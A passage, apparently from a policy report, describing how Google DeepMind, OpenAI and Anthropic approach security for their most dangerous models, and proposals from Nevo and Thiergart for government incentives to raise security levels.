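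Developers' policies fit this account. In mid-2025, according to Nevo, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 security for models that would substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. SL2 is not meant to stop criminal syndicates or insiders. OpenAI's policy for its most dangerous biological and chemical capabilities committed it to no specific security measures or benchmarks. Anthropic has since gone further. Its October 2026 plan to run some models in isolated environments falls well short of the whole SL5 Standard, but it shows that at least one company is willing to accept part of the burden alone.

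Governments could change the incentives. Thiergart suggests offering cheaper power, or exemptions from some building regulations, to companies that reach a given security level. Nevo proposes that the government own the full-scale facilities and run them with private partners, as it does the national laboratories. He also recommends developing the tools now without requiring anyone to use them yet. That approach costs money but hardly slows research until a company turns the restrictions on. The company would then still want its rivals to do the same.
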